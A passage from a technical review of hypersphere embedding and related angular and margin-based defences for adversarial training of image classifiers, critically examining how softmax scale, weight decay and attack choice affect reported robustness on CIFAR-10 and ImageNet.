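On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues use $s=15$ and $m=0.2$. They add HE to PGD-AT (plain adversarial training with PGD), TRADES and adversarial logit pairing. In the table, CE is cross-entropy, $x'$ is the image during the attack and $x^*$ is the final attacked image.

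| Method | Loss that training lowers | Loss that the attack raises |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x^*),y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),y)$ |
| PGD-AT with HE | $\mathcal L^m(x^*,y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(\tilde f(x'),y)$ |
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x^*),f(x))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),f(x))$ |
| TRADES with HE | $\mathcal L^m(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde f(x^*),\tilde f(x))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(\tilde f(x'),\tilde f(x))$ |

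The scale $s$ appears only in $\mathcal L^m$. The attacks and the TRADES penalty on changed predictions use the bare cosines, which is equivalent to setting $s = 1$. PGD-AT applies the margin to the attacked image, while TRADES applies it to the clean one.

A reviewer of the paper by Pang and colleagues objected that the TRADES penalty should be a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a cross-entropy. The two differ by the entropy of the clean prediction. An attacker who changes only $x'$ cannot affect that entropy, so the choice does not change the attack, but it slightly changes training.

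### Wasted movement in the attack

Pang and colleagues' main argument concerns the direction in which PGD moves. The gradient of cross-entropy is a sum over the wrong classes, each weighted by its probability. They assume that one wrong class, $y^*$, has nearly all of that probability, which leaves a single term. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so positive factors drop out and the attack follows

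$$-\nabla_{x'}\big(\|z'\|\cos\theta'\big)=-\cos\theta'\,\nabla_{x'}\|z'\|-\|z'\|\,\nabla_{x'}\cos\theta'$$

where $\theta'$ is the angle between the embedding $z'$ and the vector $W_y-W_{y^*}$. The network prefers the wrong class once $\theta'$ passes 90 degrees. The first term on the right changes only the length of the embedding, which has no effect on the prediction when the constants are gone. Normalising the embedding removes this term and leaves the one that turns the embedding towards the boundary.

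When the change to each colour value is limited, the wasted length term can do more harm than its size suggests. Suppose the useful term is −1, −2 and +2 for three colour values, and the length term is +3, −1 and +1. The sums are +2, −3 and +3. The attacker uses only the signs, so it moves the first value a full step in the wrong direction.

The wasted term contains the factor $\cos\theta'$, which goes to zero at the boundary, so normalising should help most in the first few steps of an attack. Pang and colleagues tested this on a network trained without a defence. Normalising the embedding inside the attack lowered the network's accuracy from 67.09% to 62.89% after one step and from 50.37% to 33.75% after two.

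The result of this experiment has another possible explanation. Dividing an embedding by its length also shrinks all the class scores, and smaller scores alone can strengthen an attack on an undefended network with saturated probabilities. A control that divided the scores by a constant would separate the two effects. Another of the paper's reviewers suggested making adversarial images on a network with HE and checking whether they fool a network without HE unusually often. The paper's transfer experiments instead test images made on ordinary networks against networks with HE.

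### Hard examples

The same split appears when training differentiates the loss with respect to the network's weights $\omega$:

$$-\nabla_\omega L=\sum_{l\neq y}f(x)_l\,\|W_y-W_l\|\,\big(\cos\theta_{yl}\,\nabla_\omega\|z\|+\|z\|\,\nabla_\omega\cos\theta_{yl}\big)$$

where $\theta_{yl}$ is the angle between $z$ and $W_y-W_l$. Training can therefore lower the loss on an image it already classifies correctly by lengthening the embedding. Longer embeddings also carry more weight in the update, through the factor $\|z\|$. Pang and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which easy images grow longer embeddings and crowd out the hard ones, which in adversarial training are mostly the attacked images. With unit-length embeddings only the change in the cosine remains. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so an easy image soon has little left to contribute.

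The scale $s$ determines how far normalisation shifts training towards hard images. Ordinary cross-entropy already gives a confidently classified image little weight, because the probabilities $f(x)_l$ of the wrong classes are close to zero. A softmax over unscaled cosines would give such an image more weight. With ten evenly spread classes, even a perfect embedding would leave about 75% of the probability on the wrong classes. With $s=15$ and $m=0.2$, this falls to about 0.001%, so the scale is needed for normalisation to have the claimed effect.

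After 70 epochs of training, Pang and colleagues compared the gradient's size on attacked images with its size on the clean originals. The ratio was higher with HE, as they had predicted. This doesn't show that a higher ratio is always useful. One reviewer asked what happens with images too unclear for people to recognise, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images are that unclear.

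The cosine also gives the most weight to images at the decision boundary and less to images that the attack has pushed far beyond it, because its derivative with respect to the angle, $-\sin\theta$, is largest in size at 90 degrees. A modified version, m-HE, replaces $\cos\theta_l$ with $-\theta_l$. It raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 59.36% to 59.90% for PGD-AT but lowered it from 62.02% to 61.83% for TRADES. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

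### Class vectors of equal length

Normalising the weight vectors is meant to stop classes with longer vectors from occupying more of the feature space at the expense of others. If two class vectors are at right angles and one is twice as long as the other, the boundary between them lies where $2\cos\theta=\sin\theta$, about 63 degrees from the longer vector and 27 degrees from the shorter one. With equal lengths, it would be 45 degrees from both.

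The update to a class vector shows how the lengths become unequal:

$$-\nabla_{W_l}L=\sum_{x:\,y=l}z-\sum_x f(x)_l\,z$$

Training adds the embeddings of a class's own images to its class vector and subtracts the embeddings of all images, each in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. A class with more images, or with longer embeddings, therefore tends to get a longer vector. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but the attack upsets this balance. An untargeted attack usually makes the network classify a dog as a cat, and rarely as an aeroplane, because the network places dogs and cats close together.

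Successful attacks also make the class vectors oscillate. For example, the embedding of an attacked dog image points towards the cat class. Training adds that embedding to the dog vector, which turns the vector towards the cat class and changes its length. Later batches pull it back. Normalising the weights removes the effect of the length changes, but the vector still turns.

When the embeddings and class vectors both have unit length, a margin between cosines sets a minimum distance from the embedding to the decision boundary that depends only on the angle between the class vectors. For ten evenly spread classes, a margin of 0.2 keeps an embedding at least $0.2/1.49\approx0.13$ from the boundary. PGD-AT, like TLA, applies the margin to the attacked image, so this distance remains after the training attack. TRADES applies the margin to the clean image, so a perturbation can remove that distance.

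### Results on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, for 100 epochs with ten attack steps per batch. They tested with a budget of 0.031 and a PGD step size of 0.003. The table includes two attacks that do not maximise cross-entropy, FAB and the feature attack, the second of which works on the embedding.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-500 | Feature attack | FAB |
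|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | 52.38% | 51.23% |
| PGD-AT with HE | 86.19% | 59.36% | 57.59% | 52.88% | 54.45% |
| Logit pairing | 87.18% | 52.29% | 50.13% | 49.55% | 50.54% |
| Logit pairing with HE | 89.91% | 57.69% | 51.78% | 48.64% | 51.86% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% | 55.09% | 53.58% |
| TRADES with HE | 84.88% | 62.02% | 60.75% | 58.13% | 53.50% |

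Under PGD-20, HE adds between 5.39 and 5.54 points to all three methods. It helps less under the other attacks. HE improves PGD-AT by only half a point under the feature attack, and makes TRADES 0.08 points worse under FAB. For logit pairing, running PGD for 500 steps instead of 20 cuts the gain from 5.40 points to 1.65.

When the methods are compared by the lowest accuracy in each row, HE adds 1.65 points to PGD-AT, subtracts 0.91 from logit pairing and leaves TRADES almost unchanged. These lowest accuracies still overstate robustness, because an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, and different attacks break different images. A reviewer asked for accuracy under the union of the attacks, but the published table does not include it.

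HE does improve accuracy under some attacks that don't rely on cross-entropy. It raises PGD-AT's accuracy by 3.22 points under FAB and TRADES's by 3.04 points under the feature attack. Under DeepFool, it raises PGD-AT's accuracy by 4.30 points but lowers TRADES's by 0.22. PGD-AT kept about 84% accuracy with and without HE under an attack based on the Carlini–Wagner objective, so that attack was far too weak to be informative.

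Pang and colleagues also tried SPSA and a similar attack, NES. Both used the difference between the true class's score and the highest wrong score as their objective. After 80 steps, the effect of HE ranged from a loss of 1.25 points to a gain of 0.76. These attacks are weak, since they left between 64% and 70% accuracy, but a five-point improvement in robustness should probably still have been visible in the results.

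### Putting the training scale into the attack

To check for masked gradients, Pang and colleagues attacked the PGD-AT network with HE using its training loss $\mathcal L^m$, including the scale and margin. Accuracy fell from 59.36% to 55.25% under PGD-20 and from 57.59% to 52.54% under PGD-500. The lead over ordinary PGD-AT shrank from 5.39 points to 1.28 under PGD-20 and from 5.96 to 0.91 under PGD-500. They conclude that the network with HE is still more robust than the one without. That is correct for these two networks, but changing the loss removed more than three-quarters of the lead under both attacks.

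The margin cannot be responsible for the drop. The gradient of the training loss is

$$\nabla_{x'}\mathcal L^m=-s\sum_{l\neq y}p_l\,\nabla_{x'}(\cos\theta_y-\cos\theta_l),\qquad p_l=\frac{e^{s\cos\theta_l}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y-m)}+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

The margin $m$ appears only in the denominator, which is the same for every wrong class, so changing $m$ changes only the length of the gradient, which PGD discards. The scale $s$, however, changes the relative weights of the wrong classes.

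This calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how large the effect is. Suppose an image's cosine similarity is 0.6 with the true class, 0.5 with the next-closest class and −0.1 with each of the remaining eight.

| Scale | Probability of the true class | Probability of the rival | Probability of each other class | Rival's share of the weight on wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1$ | 17.0% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 19% |
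| $s=15$ | 81.7% | 18.2% | 0.002% | 99.9% |

At $s=15$, the attack puts nearly all its weight on raising the rival class above the true class, which requires the rival to gain only 0.1 in cosine. At $s=1$, it puts 81% of its weight on eight classes that would each need to gain 0.7. The predicted class and the set of adversarial examples are the same at both scales.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives the same tendency in general form. As the scale grows, the attack's direction in the space of class scores approaches a "label-flip" vector, which raises one class's score and lowers another's. When the scale is close to zero, every wrong class has the same weight. If the class vectors are also evenly spread, the attack only moves the embedding away from its own class vector, much like the untargeted attack that failed against MMC.

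An unscaled attack is weaker but still works, because moving the embedding away from the true class reduces that class's lead over every rival, including the nearest one. If the class vectors are evenly spread, the other eight cosines are about −0.14, and the attacker can turn the embedding equally easily in every direction, the unscaled attack closes the gap to the nearest rival about 91% as fast as the best direction would. A real network makes some directions harder than others, so the slowdown could be larger, but the estimate is more consistent with a drop of a few points than with a collapse.

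The calculation also weakens the argument about wasted movement, which assumes that a single wrong class has nearly all of the wrong probability. This is impossible with unscaled cosines and ten evenly spread classes. Normalising the embedding removes the useless length term, but without a scale it spreads the remaining effort over classes that hardly matter.

Training may add to the effect. According to the formulas, the training attack also uses unscaled cosines, so the network learns to resist the images that this attack produces. A scaled attack at test time is then both better aimed and unlike the attacks used in training. Training a second network on scaled attacks would show whether this recovers part of the lost gain.

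### Scale in other defences

A reviewer of the paper by Pang and colleagues warned that dividing the final layer's weights by a large constant can greatly improve accuracy under PGD without making a network more robust. The warning applies to the whole field, because a training method can accidentally change the scale of the class scores.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied the class scores of a TRADES network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Accuracy under PGD changed markedly, even though the scaling does not change the network's prediction on any image. They instead attack a softmax over $s\cos\theta_l$, where $\theta_l$ is the angle between the image's embedding and the weight vector for class $l$, so rescaling the network's scores has no effect on the attack. The attacker still has to choose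 $s$, and the example above shows that 1 can be a poor choice.

Scores that are too large cause the opposite problem. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 defence whose scores were so large that the gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate measure of robustness. With HE and $s=15$, the cosines of two evenly spread classes can differ by at most 1.49, so the odds between them are at most about five billion to one. Ordinary computer arithmetic doesn't round the smaller probability to zero, so the scaled attack avoids both problems.

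An attacker can also avoid choosing a scale by using AutoAttack's DLR objective, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{g_y-\max_{l\neq y}g_l}{g_{(1)}-g_{(3)}}$$

where $g_l$ is the score of class $l$, and $g_{(1)}$ and $g_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the DLR is $-0.1/0.7\approx-0.14$ whether the scores are the bare cosines or fifteen times as large. It becomes positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

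Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives more weight to training images that PGD can fool in few steps. Its apparent robustness depended partly on the scale of its scores. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the scores by ten inside the attack, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. A longer attack, with 200 small PGD steps, had barely lowered accuracy and so did not reveal the problem.

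The same multiplication weakened PGD against plain adversarial training, raising accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61%. Hitaj and colleagues tried scales from 0.01 to 100 and found that plain adversarial training was least accurate at its natural scale of 1. It is therefore fair to compare the HE network under the scaled attack with the PGD-AT baseline under the ordinary one, because each attack is suited to the scores of the network it targets. However, nobody has shown that 15 is the most damaging scale for the HE network.

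*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports strong adversarial robustness for networks trained at a high softmax temperature, and examines the gradient that PGD follows in order to explain this result. Temperature is the inverse of scale, so a high temperature flattens the softmax just as a small $s$ does. For such a network, accuracy under PGD is convincing evidence of robustness only if the attacker has tried other scales or used an objective like DLR.

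### The ablation and the choice of scale

Pang and colleagues tested the parts of HE separately for PGD-AT, and the result is odd.

| Part of HE applied to PGD-AT | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.75% | 53.97% |
| Normalised embeddings only | 86.43% | 54.46% |
| Normalised class vectors only | 87.28% | 53.93% |
| Both | 86.20% | 58.95% |
| Both, with the margin | 86.19% | 59.36% |

Normalising only the embeddings adds 0.49 points and normalising only the class vectors subtracts 0.04, but normalising both adds 4.98. Under the theory, each normalisation has its own benefit, which doesn't explain why neither has much effect without the other.

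A mismatch of scale would produce this pattern. When only the embeddings have unit length, the network can still sharpen its softmax by lengthening the class vectors. When only the class vectors have unit length, it can lengthen the embeddings. In both cases the attack uses the same sharpened probabilities as training. The scales differ only when both have unit length, because the attack then uses a softmax with a fixed scale of 1 while training uses 15. The two kinds of normalisation might also make each other more effective, apart from any mismatch of scale. Repeating the ablation with the scaled attack would distinguish the explanations, but Pang and colleagues report results for that attack only on the complete method.

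The margin makes a modest difference. It adds 0.41 points to PGD-AT. For TRADES with a scale of 15, raising $m$ from 0 to 0.2 improved accuracy under PGD-20 from 60.35% to 62.02% and clean accuracy from 82.53% to 84.88%. At $m=0.5$, these fell to 56.27% and 74.71%.

The scale matters far more. The table gives results for TRADES with HE and a margin of 0.2.

| Scale $s$ in training | Clean | PGD-20 |
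|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.34% | 50.33% |
| 5 | 85.70% | 58.75% |
| 10 | 85.30% | 60.17% |
| 15 | 84.88% | 62.02% |
| 20 | 77.67% | 57.51% |

Pang and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy, which is common in adversarial training. But the gap between the training scale and the attack scale also widens from $s=1$ to $s=15$, which could raise measured accuracy without making the network more robust. At $s=1$ the two scales match, and the network is 6.15 points less accurate under PGD-20 than ordinary TRADES. This comparison is also confounded, because a normalised softmax with a scale of 1 is hard to train. Results vary by nearly twelve points depending on $s$, so anyone who uses HE needs to tune it, preferably against an attack that doesn't depend on the scale.

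### Cost, faster training and ImageNet

HE adds almost no computation because it only normalises vectors the network already computes. Pang and colleagues timed it with two accelerated forms of adversarial training. FastAT takes one attack step per batch from a random start, and FreeAT reuses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the weights.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
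|---|---|---|---|
| FastAT | 83.80% | 46.40% | 11.38 |
| FastAT with HE | 82.58% | 52.55% | 11.48 |
| FreeAT | 77.21% | 46.14% | 15.78 |
| FreeAT with HE | 76.85% | 50.98% | 15.87 |

Training took less than 1% longer in both cases. TLA, by comparison, needs a pool of extra images to pick its negatives from. HE also seemed to reduce the number of attack steps needed in training. PGD-AT with HE and three attack steps per batch scored 53.22% under PGD-20, slightly more than the 52.67% that PGD-AT without HE reached with seven steps. This half-point difference means little, because the scaled attack lowered the score of the fully trained network with HE by four points.

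The largest gains are on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Pang and colleagues used FreeAT with a budget of 4/255, a scale of 10 and a margin of 0.2.

| Network | Clean, without and with HE | PGD-50, without and with HE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.28% and 61.83% | 31.39% and 39.85% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.20% and 65.41% | 35.87% and 42.60% |
| WRN-50-2 | 64.18% and 65.28% | 35.38% and 43.47% |
| WRN-101-2 | 66.15% and 66.37% | 38.23% and 45.04% |

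HE improved accuracy under PGD by 6.7 to 8.5 points without lowering clean accuracy on any network. But a flat softmax misdirects an attack more when there are more classes. If the example above had 998 other classes at a cosine of −0.1 instead of eight, the nearest rival would get only 0.2% of the weight at a scale of 1, compared with 29% at a scale of 10. At a scale of 1, the attack would move the embedding away from its own class but not towards any particular other class. The paper reports no scaled attack for ImageNet or for the accelerated methods, so these gains are less certain than the one for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, most of which disappeared under a scaled attack.

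This doubt doesn't apply to tests on ordinary image corruptions such as blur, fog and heavy compression, because those tests don't use gradients. Averaged over all corruption types and strengths, HE raised accuracy from 77.23% to 77.29% for PGD-AT, from 75.36% to 75.78% for TRADES and from 77.73% to 80.55% for logit pairing. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 28.22% to 30.04%. The two larger gains are close to the gains in clean accuracy, which were 2.73 points for logit pairing and 1.55 for the ResNet-50. HE therefore seems to have made these two networks more accurate in general while adding little resistance to corruption.

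### The AutoAttack figures

After reviewers asked for stronger tests, Pang and colleagues trained new PGD-AT networks with HE and evaluated them with AutoAttack. The WRN-34-10 had 53.16% adversarial accuracy and 86.25% clean accuracy. The WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide, had 53.74% adversarial accuracy and 85.14% clean accuracy, which they describe as the best result at the time without additional training data. They also ran RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, on 1,000 test images, and the two networks had 57.8% and 59.0% accuracy respectively.

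AutoAttack uses the DLR objective alongside cross-entropy, so a flat softmax cannot have inflated these figures much. However, the AutoAttack table contains only networks with HE, with no baseline to compare them against. It also omits TRADES with HE, the combination with the highest accuracy under PGD. One reviewer asked whether PGD-AT with HE had been chosen because it did better under AutoAttack.

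The ordinary PGD-AT network from the main results would be a suitable baseline only if its training settings matched those of the new networks. Pang and colleagues trained the new networks with $5\times10^{-4}$ weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed how much this setting matters by training a WRN-34-10 with PGD-AT and no HE at three levels of weight decay.

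| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, but accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 5.76 points, more than the gain from HE measured under PGD-20. Comparing the new HE network with a baseline trained at a weight decay of $2\times10^{-4}$ would suggest that HE adds more than four points, but a baseline trained at the same weight decay as the HE network comes within one point of it.

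## Added penalties on angles and norms

Only studies that run AutoAttack on networks with and without hypersphere embedding (HE) can settle whether it gains even that last point. Two later papers include such tests among their baselines. One proposes penalties on the angles between embeddings and class vectors, and the other proposes a penalty on how steeply the class scores change with the pixels. In their CIFAR-10 results, HE's effect under AutoAttack ranges from a loss of 0.95 points to a gain of 1.57.

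### Two penalties on angles

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*, argue that PGD-AT and TRADES, which predate HE, leave much of the information in the angles unused. Their method, Angular-AT, adds two terms to adversarial training with a normalised softmax. The first is the squared angle between an attacked image's embedding and the weight vector of its true class:

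$$\ell_{\text{wfc}}=(\theta_y')^2=\big[\arccos(\hat W_y\cdot\hat z')\big]^2$$

Here "wfc" stands for weight-feature compactness. Cross-entropy also pulls the embedding towards its class vector, but this pull nearly vanishes once the true class has a high probability. For example, with ten evenly spread classes and a scale of 15, an embedding might be 60 degrees from its own class vector and equidistant from the other nine. The true class already has a probability of 99.8%, so the pull from cross-entropy is only about 0.03 per radian. Yet the embedding is half as far from the nearest boundary as it would be at its class vector. With the weight used in Angular-AT, the squared angle adds a pull of 1.15, roughly forty times as much. A CosFace margin of 0.2 would have a similar but weaker effect, raising the pull from cross-entropy to about 0.5.

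The second term spreads out the class vectors. It borrows from the Tammes problem, which asks how to place a number of points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. For each of the $C$ classes, the term takes the cosine with the closest other class vector, and then averages:

$$\ell_{\text{sep}}=\frac1C\sum_{l}\max_{k\neq l}\,\hat W_l\cdot\hat W_k$$

For ten classes, the term's lowest value is $-1/9$, reached at the arrangement that the Max-Mahalanobis center loss fixes in advance. The term doesn't depend on the images, so its gradient reaches only the final layer, and the rest of the network has to adapt to that layer's changes.

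The full objective is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos\theta'_y}}{\sum_l e^{s\cos\theta'_l}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{wfc}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{sep}}$$

with $s=15$, $\alpha=0.55$, $\beta=0.48$ and no CosFace margin. Fakorede and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and kept those with the best results. On CIFAR-10 they trained a WRN-34-10 for 100 epochs with ten attack steps per batch and a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, and repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

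### Angular-AT under AutoAttack

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 0.031. The C&W column is a 20-step PGD attack on the Carlini–Wagner objective.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | C&W | PGD-500 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.28% | 51.80% | 54.79% | 51.83% | 55.96% |
| PGD-AT with HE | 86.19% | 51.65% | 55.12% | 57.49% | 59.36% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 53.06% | 54.17% | 54.84% | 56.48% |
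| TRADES with HE | 82.98% | 52.11% | 54.92% | 60.31% | 61.34% |
| Angular-AT | 86.52% | 52.69% | 56.25% | 63.28% | 64.01% |

Under AutoAttack, HE lowers accuracy by 0.15 points for PGD-AT and by 0.95 for TRADES. Angular-AT beats PGD-AT by 8.05 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.89 under AutoAttack. Ordinary TRADES beats Angular-AT by 0.37 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower.

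Angular-AT did better on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy was 25.32%, which was 1.43 points above PGD-AT (23.89%) and 0.67 above TRADES (24.65%). Adding HE again lowered accuracy slightly, to 23.55% for PGD-AT and 24.10% for TRADES. On Tiny ImageNet, Fakorede and colleagues ran only PGD-20 and the C&W attack. Angular-AT led PGD-AT by 5.00 points under PGD-20 and 1.75 under C&W.

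### Which networks the baselines describe

Pang and colleagues reported 53.16% under AutoAttack for PGD-AT with HE, 1.51 points more than Fakorede and colleagues did for the same method and architecture. Both papers state a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, but the lower figure may not come from a network trained with that value. In the "PGD-AT with HE" row of Fakorede and colleagues, the clean and PGD-20 accuracies are identical to those in Pang and colleagues' main results, and PGD-500 differs in one digit. Those main results come from an earlier network than the one that scored 53.16%. The clean, PGD-20 and PGD-500 figures for TRADES also match. Fakorede and colleagues very likely copied these numbers, although they don't say so, and they give error bars only for their own method. The AutoAttack figures must come from elsewhere, because Pang and colleagues published none for these networks.

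If the 51.65% belongs to a network trained with weaker weight decay, that alone could explain the difference, since weight decay changed ordinary PGD-AT's results by several points. If Fakorede and colleagues trained the network themselves with the stated settings, chance could also explain the 1.5-point difference, which is about what we would expect between two runs given the seed-to-seed variation Ye and colleagues measured on their wider network.

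The PGD-AT row is also odd, because accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.03 points lower than under PGD-500. The gap is usually several points for networks trained this way. The row may combine figures from different networks, which would make the comparison less closely matched than it looks.

In Pang and colleagues' own results, HE led by about one point on the WRN-34-10 at equal weight decay. On the wider WRN-34-20, they reached 53.26% with ordinary PGD-AT, only 0.48 points below HE. Neither comparison controls for chance or for the other training settings.

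### Compactness and separation

Fakorede and colleagues also trained Angular-AT with each penalty removed, again with four seeds. Unlike the baselines, these networks certainly share their settings.

| Loss | PGD-500 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax only | 62.34% | 53.91% | 50.97% |
| With the compactness term | 61.52% | 56.85% | 53.10% |
| With the separation term | 63.37% | 55.06% | 51.15% |
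| With both | 63.28% | 56.35% | 52.69% |

The compactness term raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.13 points, far more than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3), but lowers accuracy under PGD-500 by 0.82 points. The separation term raises accuracy by 1.03 points under PGD-500 and by 0.18 under AutoAttack, though the AutoAttack gain could be chance. Adding separation to compactness lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.41 points.

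Fakorede and colleagues keep both terms because separation makes up for the accuracy that compactness loses under PGD. This is a poor reason, since a higher score under PGD alone has no value. If AutoAttack fools the classifier on an image, the classifier is not robust on that image, even if PGD fails to fool it. The best version of Angular-AT in their results omits the separation term and, at 53.10%, matches ordinary TRADES.

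Geometry helps explain why separation adds so little. Ten perpendicular class vectors would be $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart, only about 5% less than the 1.49 of the best possible arrangement. Cross-entropy already pushes class vectors apart, so there may be little left to gain. Pulling embeddings closer to their class vectors can widen the gap much more, as the example at 60 degrees suggests. The balance could differ with a hundred or a thousand classes, where spreading the vectors is harder, but Fakorede and colleagues ran this ablation only on CIFAR-10.

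In the ablation, the normalised softmax without a margin or penalty scores 50.97%, below the 51.80% listed for ordinary PGD-AT. The score is 51.65% with the CosFace margin and 53.10% with the squared angle. If the rows are comparable, normalisation alone reduces robustness slightly, and encouraging compact classes restores it.

### Why cross-entropy can grow norms instead of margins

Normalising the last layer does not stop earlier layers from amplifying a small change in the pixels. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, penalise this amplification directly.

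A network with piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, is linear in a small region around each image. Let $g_l(x)$ be the score of class $l$ and $w_l(x)$ its gradient with respect to the pixels. The effective margin $\tilde m$ is the smallest value of $(g_y-g_l)/\|w_y-w_l\|$ over the wrong classes $l$, which is the approximate input margin that Elsayed and colleagues used. It is exact only if the network stays linear up to the decision boundary.

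Cross-entropy training can lower the loss without changing this margin. In a two-class problem where the true class leads by 2, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})\approx0.127$. Doubling the final layer's weights doubles the lead to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018, but it also doubles the gradients in the denominator, so $\tilde m$ stays the same. Scores are easy to scale up in a deep network. For example, doubling every layer's weights in a five-layer network without bias terms, residual connections or normalisation layers multiplies all the scores by 32.

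Effective margin regularisation (EMR) adds the squared gradient norms to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{g_y(x)}}{\sum_l e^{g_l(x)}}+\lambda\sum_l\|w_l(x)\|^2$$

The penalty discourages large scores, but shrinking them raises the cross-entropy. Support vector machines make the same trade-off by combining a hinge loss with a penalty on the weights. Ordinary weight decay also discourages large scores, but it penalises all the weights equally, whether or not they make the scores more sensitive to changes in the training images.

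### The penalty without adversarial training

Liu and Chan first tested EMR on two small networks, a fully connected one for MNIST and a four-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10. They attacked the MNIST network using PGD-20 with a budget of 0.1, a third of the usual 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 network using PGD-10 with a budget of 0.031. The rows without EMR use whichever weight decay gave the highest accuracy under attack. The last column shows the average effective margin over correctly classified test images.

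| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD | Effective margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 96.5% | 48.4% | 1.31 |
| MNIST, EMR | 97.5% | 87.6% | 2.24 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.7% | 92.6% | 2.34 |
| MNIST, adversarial training with EMR | 98.7% | 92.8% | 2.42 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 55.8% | 4.2% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, EMR | 69.8% | 16.4% | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 63.6% | 32.6% | 1.03 |
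| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with EMR | 62.8% | 33.4% | 1.08 |

On MNIST, EMR comes within five points of adversarial training without using any attacked images. On CIFAR-10, it reaches half of adversarial training's accuracy under attack. These accuracies are only upper bounds because they come from short PGD searches, and EMR flattens the class scores, which can cause PGD to miss attacks that would succeed. The larger effective margins are measured without an attack, but the measurement relies on the linear approximation that training optimises.

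Weight decay also has a large effect. On MNIST, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from 4.7% to 48.4%. Raising it to 0.1 reduced both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the setting that gave 4.2% accuracy under attack also lowered clean accuracy by 27 points.

Liu and Chan also compare EMR with large-margin softmax, a forerunner of SphereFace that multiplies the angle to the true class by an integer $m$. On MNIST, with $m=4$, it reached 60.6% under PGD, well below EMR. On CIFAR-10, training converged only with $m=1$, which adds no margin, so the comparison there doesn't test angular margins. With adversarial training, the "large-margin" network scored 32.96% and the ordinary one 32.58%. This 0.38-point gap indicates how much results vary by chance, and it is nearly half as large as EMR's gain of 0.83 points.

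### A cheaper version for large networks

Computing EMR exactly takes one gradient per class for every batch. For larger networks, Liu and Chan replace it with the gradient of a single weighted average of the scores:

$$\Big\|\nabla_x\sum_l p_l\,g_l(x)\Big\|^2=\sum_l\sum_k p_l\,p_k\;w_l(x)\cdot w_k(x)$$

The weights $p_l$ come from a softmax with an adjustable temperature, and training treats them as constants. At a very low temperature only the predicted class counts, and at a very high one all classes count equally.

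This approximation departs from the theory. Suppose two classes have gradients $(5,0)$ and $(-5,0)$. With equal weights, the average gradient is zero and so is the penalty, although the gradient difference in the margin's denominator has length 10. Liu and Chan defend the cross terms by arguing that they make the gradients of different classes less similar. But if the gradients' lengths are fixed, making them less similar increases the length of their difference, which reduces the effective margin. Liu and Chan also report that high temperatures generally work better with adversarial training, and the approximation differs most from the exact penalty at those temperatures. Any gain on large networks may therefore come from something other than wider effective margins.

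The table gives their results for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. They ran HE from its official code with default settings, but tuned EMR's settings and the baselines' weight decay.

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.35% | 52.30% | 50.31% |
| PGD-AT with HE | 84.53% | 59.80% | 51.88% |
| PGD-AT with EMR | 85.74% | 54.62% | 52.20% |
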